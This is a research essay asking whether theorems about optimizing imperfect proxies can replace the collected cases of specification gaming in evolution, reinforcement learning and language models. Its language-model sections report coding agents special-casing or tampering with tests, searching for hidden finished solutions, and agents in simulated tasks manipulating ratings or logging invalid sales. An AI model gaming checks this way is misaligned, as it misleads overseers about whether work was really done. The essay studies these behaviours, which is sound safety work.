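# Can theorems about optimizing imperfect proxies replace the record of gaming across AI paradigms?

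## Two ways to predict gaming: collected cases and theorems

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when an AI system scores well on the objective its designers wrote down but doesn't do what they wanted. A standard example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward, to play it. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat learned to turn in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching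 fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way down the track.

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. For the boat, this is a well-run race. The *proxy* is the measurable objective that the system trains on instead, in this case points. *Gaming* means raising the proxy in a way that fails or harms the true objective. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for options scoring higher on an objective, such as OpenAI's training procedure, evolution, or a planner that compares routes before moving. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use "optimising" equally loosely, to mean a search that tends towards higher proxy reward but need not reach the maximum.

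*Optimization pressure* is how hard the search pushes towards the highest proxy scores. A simple way to picture it is to keep only the options that score above a threshold, with a higher threshold meaning more pressure. A proxy that is a good guide under low pressure can be a terrible one under high pressure. For example, a boat that moves along the course hits more targets than one that sits at the start, so a clumsy learner scores more points as it makes more progress. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one may stay closer to what the designer intended. The "hacking threshold" in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) is the point past which further pressure on the proxy lowers the true reward.

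### Induction and deduction

Deep learning may be replaced by a *successor paradigm* for building capable AI. A paradigm is a family of methods, such as deep learning or evolutionary computation. People who predict that the successor's systems will also game their objectives argue either from collected cases of gaming across paradigms or from theorems about optimizing imperfect proxies.

One way to predict gaming is induction from cases. Researchers have found it in evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learners and language models, which are very different from each other, so it will probably appear in the next paradigm too. Skalse and colleagues cite the boat alongside an evolved circuit that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, include padded answers and flattery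 among the examples from language models. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already reasoned this way in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They argued that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem" because it had appeared in so many domains, and they expected more of it as agents and environments grew more complex.

This is decent evidence with two weaknesses. First, a list of failures doesn't show how often imperfect proxies fail. Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples in 2020, but nobody was compiling the cases where an imperfect proxy worked, and OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the boat that such proxies often work well. Second, past cases help predict the next one only if they have something in common that it will share. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) raises the question of whether proxy failures in economics, academia,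 machine learning and ecology have one mechanism behind them or only look alike.

The deductive route starts from the claim that optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to gaming, whatever does the optimizing. The idea predates most AI research on gaming. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He was talking about monetary targets and, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, thought of it as a throwaway remark. The shorter version now called Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Braganza, John and colleagues credit that version to Strathern in 1997.

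Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, broke the law into four mechanisms, before researchers had proved most of the relevant theorems. A *Goodhart effect*, the weakening or reversal of the link between proxy and true objective under optimization, can come about in any of these ways:

- **Regressional:** whoever selects for a high proxy score also selects for the error in it, so the true value tends to fall short of the score.
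- **Extremal:** very high scores come from unusual situations, in which the relationship that held in ordinary ones no longer does.
- **Causal:** the designer's own intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them.
- **Adversarial:** some other agent with different goals acts on the proxy, like the people in the (possibly apocryphal) story who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

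These kinds differ a lot in how worrying they are. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable, and in their simple model of it the proxy is the true value plus normally distributed noise. In that model, picking options with higher scores still gets you higher true value on average, though less than the scores indicate. So someone who proves that Goodhart effects are inevitable, and means this kind, has predicted only that shortfall. The burning boat in the lagoon looks more like the extremal kind.

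Stronger deductive statements came from AI researchers. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considered a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often" push the remaining variables to extreme values, which is bad news if people care about one of those. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, drop the "often". They argue that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation leaves out, whatever alignment method its makers use. Their main result needs four axioms:

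- quality has several dimensions;
- the evaluation covers fewer of them than there are;
- the agent's effort responds to the evaluation;
- effort is finite.

A fifth axiom, about how tools interact, extends the argument to agents that use many tools.

Wang and Huang hope that no alignment researcher could deny any of these assumptions, and they do look hard to deny. But the proof also makes an assumption that isn't on the list. It assumes that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of qualities, and that the evaluation shifts some of the weights away from the designer's own. The conclusion compares the agent with the best possible division of effort, and an agent can fall short of that while still leaving its designer far better off than with no agent.

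### The boat as a Markov decision process

Some of the theorems concern sequences of choices, modeled as *Markov decision processes*. Such a process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. It also has a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies which action, or mix of actions, to take in each state.

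A simplified version of CoastRunners has two states, the course and the lagoon. On the course, the boat can race on and stay there, or turn off into the lagoon. In the lagoon, it can circle and stay there, or return to the course. The boat starts on the course, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward at each step counts nine-tenths as much as the same reward one step earlier.

The *visit count* of an action in a state is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with later steps discounted:

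$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\right]$$

Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the visit counts of every policy in this example add up to 10, and policies differ only in how they divide that total among racing, turning off and circling. A boat that always races has a count of 10 for racing. A boat that turns off immediately has a count of 1 for turning off and 9 for circling.

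Now add rewards. Let the proxy pay 1 for each step of racing, 2 for each step of circling and nothing else, and let the true objective pay 1 for racing only. The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted total reward. To compute it, group the steps by what the boat did and where, which turns the sum over time into a sum over state-action pairs:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

The proxy value is the sum of each entry in the reward vector times the matching visit count. For the circling boat, this is 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×9 + 0×0 = 18.

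| Policy | Race on | Turn off | Circle | Leave | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Turn off at once, then circle | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Turn off with probability 1/11 at each step, then circle | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 5 |

The visit counts of the policy in the bottom row lie exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, and so do both of its values. This would hold for any rewards, because value is linear in visit counts. Skalse and colleagues derive a surprising amount from this linearity.

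Two reward functions are a *hackable pair* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Points and the true objective are hackable here, since points favour circling over racing and the true objective favours racing. The definition requires only that such a disagreement exist somewhere in the *policy set*, the policies that the theorem lets the system choose among, even if training never leads the system to exploit it. Walling off the lagoon would remove circling from the policy set, and the disagreement would vanish. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the results as showing that no interesting proxy is unhackable once the policy set is large enough, though finite policy sets can allow one.

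### The substitution argument

In its most ambitious form, the deductive route would make the inductive one unnecessary:

1. Every objective that designers can use in practice is an imperfect proxy for the true objective.
2. Theorems show that strong optimization of an imperfect proxy leads to gaming.
3. A successor to deep learning will be a strong optimizer.
4. So it will game, and the case record (the collected reports of gaming across paradigms) adds nothing to the forecast.

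According to the substitution argument, theorems can replace collected cases as a way to predict gaming. If that is right, collecting cases was a good way to notice the problem but is now a poor use of a forecaster's time.

Premise 1 is well supported. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, think a complete specification of human preferences is impractical, if not impossible, because people care about more attributes of the world than anyone can list for a machine. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that even a single person rarely has a coherent set of preferences to specify. Amodei and colleagues answer the obvious counterexamples, tasks such as board games where the rules define success, by arguing that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the score, and an agent with enough reach could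 tamper with it. The premise leaves open how imperfect the proxy has to be, which is covered in the section on how much information a safe proxy must carry.

The argument depends most on premise 2, which is the subject of the four sections on omitted attributes, unhackable rewards, extreme errors and the point where true reward starts to fall. The phrase "leads to" is the problem, because each theorem holds only under certain conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy causes arbitrarily large losses of true utility under particular assumptions about preferences and resources. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth re-examines the same model and notes that proxy and true utility can sometimes reach their maximum together. Maier and colleagues want an argument that holds for any learning paradigm, yet they concede that the results they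 rely on cover specific families of probability distributions. They also admit that nobody can tell in advance which case a real system falls under, because that would require a mathematical description of the true objective. This is a problem for the substitution argument, whose theorems may well apply, because deduction alone can't establish whether they do.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what "strong" means, and the theorems differ on this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a system that drives the proxy all the way to its upper limit. Maier and colleagues consider the best-scoring fraction of possible trained models as that fraction shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang require only that effort respond to the evaluation. A successor could easily meet Wang and Huang's condition but neither of the others. The section comparing the assumptions covers which ones a new paradigm might violate.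 Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects gaming to "come roaring back" in the next paradigm, because programmers will write its reward functions in code rather than natural language. That prediction depends on a claim about how people will build the systems, which is not part of any theorem about proxies.

The conclusion makes two claims, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Even if gaming is certain, the cases could still show how soon it starts or how bad it gets. The section on whether the theorems make the cases redundant treats that as a question about probabilities. Researchers who have thought about how to weigh conceptual arguments against empirical examples don't seem to have a settled view. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. One gave conceptual arguments 60 percent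 of the weight and empirical examples 40, while admitting to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". For gaming, at least, the substitution argument would give empirical examples no weight.

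## Recorded gaming in evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning and language models

The record of gaming combines older anecdotes, mostly from evolutionary computation, with mostly recent measurements of language models. The measurements are more useful for judging how often gaming happens.

### Evolution

In evolutionary computation, a program generates a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a proxy that the researcher wrote, called the *fitness function*, and copies the high scorers with random changes to make the next generation.

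The evolved circuit that picked up signals from nearby computers came from Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency (here 25 kHz). As Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, the algorithm wired ten transistors together through a board of programmable switches, and a computer measured the output of each physical circuit. At first Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, but this failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. To get evolution started, he also rewarded the amplitude of output that was just noise.

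Some circuits exploited a loophole in the scoring by amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, using the tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score, but on an oscilloscope the output was weak and its frequency jumped around.

Bird and Layzell also report a success rate, which most such accounts lack. Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency, so the flawed reward worked half the time. A few of these oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

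*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many more stories from the researchers involved. Two are about GenProg, which repairs buggy programs by evolving patches. Its fitness function counts how many tests a candidate passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the test function then gave the whole population perfect scores, although the programs were plainly broken.

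Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared. When he randomized the inputs, organisms evolved to do the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, which let a fraction of them pass the test. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage.

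### Reinforcement learning

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built imperfect proxies on purpose instead of collecting accidental cases. They defined a true reward for each of four simulated environments and nine proxies in total, then trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. They varied the optimization pressure mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the environment.

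| Environment | How the proxy differs from the true reward | True reward drops? | Sudden onset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
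| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic cases, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway, and its proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it made the average commute much longer, because the cars on the ramp never merged. Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a *phase transition*, and someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

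In most of the cases with gaming, the proxy and true reward were still positively correlated, even for the fully trained agents, so a weak link between the two doesn't explain these results. The quality of the proxy did matter, though, since the pairs with the highest correlations showed no gaming and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

The count of five in nine is less certain than it looks. The insulin case counts as gaming because Pan and colleagues judged it as a patient who wants the cheapest treatment would. The agent lowered the patient's health risk, as its proxy rewarded, but used more insulin than was worth paying for. Many people would call health risk the better objective. Among the proxies counted as not gamed, the two from Riverraid weren't entirely free of gaming. With the shooting penalty, bigger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so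 proxy and true reward rose together. But some agents found a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. And when Pan and colleagues varied training time instead of network size, an agent with too weak a penalty on jerky movement first improved on the true reward and then got worse. Whether a proxy counts as gamed can therefore depend on which kind of optimization the experimenter increased.

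Five in nine is also not a base rate for proxies in general, because Pan and colleagues designed these proxies to study gaming. Randomly generated environments, which appear in the section on when optimizing a proxy begins to reduce the true reward, give a less selected sample.

### Language models

Coding agents are language models that edit and run code on their own. The usual proxy for their work is whether the code passes a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates several ways to game this, including:

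- *visible-test overfitting*, where the code handles the specific inputs in the tests and little else;
- *test-oracle tampering*, where the agent changes the tests or the expected answers;
- *harness tampering*, where it interferes with the software that runs the tests.

Experimenters can measure gaming by making a task impossible. They change the expected answer in one test so that no program that follows the instructions can pass, which means any pass is gaming. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Anthropic models of the same generation on a benchmark of this type. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 percent), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8 percent) and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7 percent). Opus is the strongest of the three and Haiku the weakest, so the rate didn't simply rise with capability.

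All of the passes came from overfitting to the visible tests. The models special-cased the code to satisfy the broken test, and none of the passing solutions changed the tests or the harness. The overall pass rate also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Half of the impossible tasks had tests that contradicted each other, which a single special case can't satisfy, and no model passed any of those. Sonnet passed 43 percent of the other half.

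Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counted attempts at gaming instead of successes. Gui gave eight models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux, with three runs per task. Each task was to make a change that the project's programmers had later made themselves. Gui removed those later versions from the project history and cut off the network, so the models could not find the finished solution, but nearly all of them searched for it. The attempts clustered on the hardest tasks, and two of the easier ones had none. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, met Gui's criteria on only one task, and Gui thought its behaviour there was ordinary engineering. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about everyday programming.

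Language models also game tasks that don't involve code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a customer-service agent can protect its rating by giving the rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. In another, the model has to log sales and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones. Every frontier model tested gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed the most, and two Claude models gamed the least.

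They also compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, and that training included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. This is probably the best evidence that optimization itself drives gaming in language models, because each pair shares the same starting point. It isn't conclusive, because some of the earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, and a model that can't get far enough has no chance to game.

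#### Verifiers and rubrics

Much of this training uses *verifiers*, programs that check an answer and give a reward if it passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses verifiers that sometimes accept wrong answers. It cites a task where the model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often list each example's label instead of inferring the rule, and the verifier accepts this because it checks only the labels.

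Suppose a verifier accepts 50 percent of a model's answers, and a tenth of those are wrong. Then 45 percent of all answers are correct. After more training, the verifier accepts 60 percent, but three-tenths of those are wrong, so reward has risen even though only 42 percent of all answers are now correct. Moya and colleagues show that this happens when the growing share of errors among accepted answers reduces correctness more than the additional acceptances increase it. They also produced this effect in a real language model.

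Their more troubling result is that nobody can detect wrongly accepted answers from the complete record of a training run if only the verdicts in it bear on correctness. Even with every question, answer and verdict recorded, the verdicts would be exactly the same if all the accepted answers were right. Finding the errors therefore takes an outside check on some of the answers, such as Layzell's oscilloscope. Gaming that nobody checks for never gets into the case record, so the case record probably misses the subtler cases.

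*Rubrics*, written criteria for scoring an outcome, have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulated environments, leaving out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. A language model was given the rules and the scoring rubric and proposed strategies, without being told to look for loopholes. The study compared four ways of searching for high scores, each with the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25 percent of the known loopholes. Taking many samples at once found 53.75 percent, evolutionary search 53.44 percent, and repeated prompting 42.81 percent.

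This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison between kinds of optimizer. All four methods found a large share of the loopholes, which fits the idea that gaming depends more on the objective than on the search method. But all four used a language model to search, and Liu and colleagues picked regulations they already knew had loopholes.

### Strong optimization without gaming, and newer models that game less

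The record also includes successes, mostly in passing. Lehman and colleagues say that GenProg often works as intended. In each of their GenProg stories, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by correcting the fitness function or ruling out certain behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues contrast gaming with move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a pivotal move that human experts didn't expect. A strong optimizer had found something its designers hadn't thought of, and they were delighted because they wanted it to win at Go.

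Some newer, stronger language models game less than their predecessors. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the document that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview gamed 37.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0 percent of the time. With a prompt telling the models not to game, the rates were 20.0 and 37.5 percent. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, Mythos Preview gamed 13.3 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 gamed 24.0 percent of the time. With the same kind of prompt, the Mythos Preview rate fell to 3.8 percent, but the Opus 4.6 rate was higher, at 31.6 percent.

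These rates aren't comparable with Ghosh's because the tasks differ, but they do rule out a simple law that more capable models always game more. The obvious explanation is that developers noticed the problem and trained against it, in which case the proxy improved along with the optimizer. That would be compatible with the theorems, but it would make the rate of gaming hard to predict from the strength of the optimizer alone.

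### How the catalogues came about

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only two of their four categories are about gaming, one for badly specified fitness functions and one for bugs that evolution exploited. The other two cover legitimate solutions that nobody expected and resemblances to biology.

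Krakovna and colleagues' catalogue merges older lists, including Lehman's collection, with examples that people send in. People send in more examples when the list gets attention. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a number of new entries "as a result of the recent attention" to the list. Growth in the catalogue is therefore poor evidence that gaming itself is growing.

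The catalogues also leave out many cases of gaming. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so most cases never reach a journal. Because the catalogues omit these cases and nearly all the successes, nobody can calculate a rate of gaming from them. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often evolution surprises them, which would be a start, though surprise and gaming aren't the same thing.

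A rate would also need an agreed definition. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. The studies that measure it also use different definitions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues require an action that is unintended and scores highly. By that standard, what Gui's models did would not count as reward hacking, since their searches turned up nothing and earned no reward. Pan and colleagues look for a drop in a true reward that they wrote themselves. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate gaming from welcome novelty. They describe a spectrum from move 37 to a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead, because its reward was the height of that block's bottom face.

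### What the three paradigms share besides optimization

Evolution, reinforcement learning and language models have more in common than optimization, and some of what they share might not carry over to the next paradigm. The inductive argument nevertheless counts them as separate pieces of evidence.

People wrote the objectives, and they made similar mistakes. GenProg and today's coding agents both exploit test suites written with human programmers in mind. Layzell's reward for noise and the boat's points for hitting targets were both intermediate rewards, meant to help a learner that would otherwise have had nothing to learn from. Krakovna and colleagues name badly designed intermediate rewards as a cause of gaming.

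Faulty environments are another common factor. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, found some that swam at impossible speeds by twitching quickly enough to exploit errors in the simulated physics. The frozen plane in Riverraid is a similar case. Gui believes that language models learned to search for finished solutions because earlier training environments had left those solutions accessible. If so, better environments would have prevented some of this gaming without any change to the optimizer.

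Krakovna and colleagues reply that a simulator bug is one instance of a designer's false assumption about the world, and that real tasks involve plenty of those. For example, a system that manages road traffic might find a security hole in the routing software. Their argument makes it likely that exploitable faults will exist outside simulators, but it doesn't establish how common they will be or how easy to find.

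The evidence from the three paradigms is also not fully independent. Several of Lehman and colleagues' entries come from Sims's creatures or from later projects that built on them. One of their evolutionary cases is an agent that found a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game is part of a standard reinforcement learning benchmark, usually played by deep neural networks. Language models are even harder to count as a separate paradigm, since developers train them partly with reinforcement learning, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that this training makes the gaming worse.

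## Proxies that omit valued attributes under limited resources

Evolution, reinforcement learning and language-model training all work with limited resources, and whatever replaces them will too. A system that does more of one thing usually has to do less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this tradeoff and analyze what happens when the proxy leaves out something people value.

### The model

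The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. The true utility *U(s)* rises whenever any attribute rises. The designer can include only *J* < *L* of the attributes in the proxy, which rises whenever any included attribute rises.

A state is feasible if it meets the resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$ and each attribute $i$ is at least its minimum $b_i$. The function *C* also rises in every attribute, so once it reaches zero, raising one attribute means lowering another. All three functions are continuous.

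The optimizer starts at some feasible state and moves continuously through others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that its route eventually brings the proxy toward its highest feasible value, or makes the proxy grow without limit if there is no highest value.

### Omitted attributes fall to their floors

Under Theorem 1, if an optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. The optimizer could then use those resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the original state could not have been final.

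This isn't necessarily bad. Neth gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, where the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y* alone. The best policy here is to put everything into *y*. If the floor on *x* is 0, the optimizer ends at (0, 5) with utility 10. If the floor is −10, it ends at (−10, 15) with utility 20, so the lower floor makes people better off.

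Theorem 2 has a condition that excludes such cases. For every utility level *u*, the set of states that are within the resource limit (ignoring the floors) and at least as good as *u* must be *compact*, which here amounts to not stretching to infinity in any direction. Too large a change in any direction is therefore either infeasible or bad. Neth's example fails the condition because the optimizer can trade *x* for *y* forever at a rate that people like. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition. This means that as an attribute grows, each further unit of resources devoted to it must add less and less utility.

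If the compactness condition holds, then by Theorem 2, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute *k* ends with true utility at or below any chosen level *u*, however low, provided the floor of *k* lies below some depth *B*. This depth depends on *u*, the proxy and *k*. The converse also holds. If compactness fails, there is an incomplete proxy and a route that maximizes it while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

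The main direction of the proof reuses the swap. A state is acceptable if its utility is at least *u*. By compactness, some acceptable state has the highest proxy score among them. If the floor leaves room to lower *k* a little from that state and raise a mentioned attribute, the resulting state is feasible and scores higher than every acceptable state. An optimizer that gets close enough to the highest feasible proxy score must therefore be in a state with utility below *u*.

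Because the argument concerns where the top scores lie, the result holds for any path the optimizer might take, including evolution, gradient training and explicit planning. The substitution argument needs this generality. But the result also requires the floor to be low enough for the chosen *u*, and the mathematics doesn't establish how low the floors are in any actual world.

### The floor decides how bad it gets

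Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the proxy covers revenue and engagement. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Let every floor be 0. One possible path runs along the edge of the feasible set:

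| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization raises utility at first, up to the maximum possible at the middle state. After that, the gains in revenue and engagement no longer make up for the losses in diversity and well-being. The path ends with both omitted attributes at zero and utility lower than at the start. But the final utility of 14.14 is not disastrous, and a recommender that started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with utility 12, would end with higher utility than it began with.

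Lowering the floors wouldn't change this result. The optimizer would still stop at zero, because a negative attribute has a positive square, so pushing diversity below zero would use budget instead of freeing it. The example doesn't strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as one that does. The theorem requires a cost that increases in every attribute, and a sum of squares decreases as a negative attribute increases towards zero.

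A different constraint shows what the theorem can do. Keep the same utility and proxy, but require

$$e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} + e^{s_4} \le 4$$

Start at (0, 0, 0, 0), which uses the whole budget and is the best feasible state, with utility 0. The cost now rises in every attribute everywhere, and compactness holds. With floors of −10, the optimizer ends near (0.69, 0.69, −10, −10). The proxy has gained about 1.39, and utility has fallen to about −18.6. Other floors give very different losses:

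| Floor on every attribute | Final proxy | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| −3 | 1.34 | −4.66 |
| −10 | 1.39 | −18.61 |
| −100 | 1.39 | −198.61 |

Lowering the floor on the omitted attributes from −3 to −100 hardly changes the proxy, but the damage grows more than fortyfold. Reducing an omitted attribute from 0 to −3 frees 0.95 units of the budget, and reducing it further to −10 frees less than 0.05 more. A complete optimizer still makes the further reduction, because the freed budget raises the proxy slightly and the omitted attributes have no weight in it.

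This also makes the assumption of complete optimization more important than it seems. With floors of −10, about three-quarters of the damage comes with the last 4 percent of the possible proxy gain. An optimizer that stopped just short of the maximum would avoid most of the damage if it lowered the omitted attributes no further than its proxy gain required.

So the same incomplete proxy can do minor or catastrophic harm. To predict which, a forecaster who knows that the proxy omits something would also have to find out how far the omitted attributes can fall and what the optimizer gains by lowering them. Past cases are one place to look for this information.

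Neth has another complaint about compactness, which is that it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some value, every affordable state is at least that good, and the affordable states stretch away to infinity. Yet proxies can obviously fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two replacement conditions:

- *Minimal Balance:* in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then can't reach the best outcome.
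- *Actual Balance:* some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state that puts it at its floor is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

These conditions are more plausible because they don't require very low floors or unlimited losses. Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) violates it, because a state with no diversity and 5.77 of each other attribute has utility 17.3, more than the starting 16. Optimizing the proxy still makes things worse for this recommender. Whether Actual Balance holds for a real system depends on the current state of the world, so someone would have to check.

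### Mentioning everything doesn't guarantee safety

A proxy that includes every valued attribute can still go wrong in how it trades one against another. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies with only this flaw, on feasible sets of limited size. The result depends on the frontier, the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If some frontier state has utility of at most η, then there is a proxy that rises in every valued attribute and still drives utility to η or below, whatever optimizer pursues it. If no frontier state has utility that low, no such proxy exists.

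In the recommender example, the worst state on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), with utility 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore do more harm than one that omits two of them. This can happen through a fairly ordinary mistake, such as using a weighted sum that gives revenue ten times the weight of each other attribute. The optimizer then ends at a utility of about 12.8, compared with 14.14 for the proxy that ignores diversity and well-being.

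Under the exponential constraint, the comparison reverses. With floors of −10, the same ten-to-one proxy ends at about −2.4, while the proxy that omits two attributes ends at −18.6. A small weight is enough to protect an attribute, because lowering the attribute further soon saves too little budget to justify even a small loss. One attribute would need nearly 90,000 times the weight of the others before a weighted sum drove them to their floors. When floors are low, including an attribute with a badly wrong weight is therefore much better than omitting it.

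Cross and colleagues say they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Their model doesn't include a probability distribution over proxies, which would be needed to determine how likely training is to produce a catastrophic one.

### Holding attributes fixed and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are ways to avoid their bad result. These proofs keep the compactness condition and assume that *U* and *C* are smooth, *U* is concave (roughly, it has diminishing returns) and *C* is convex (roughly, resource use rises ever faster).

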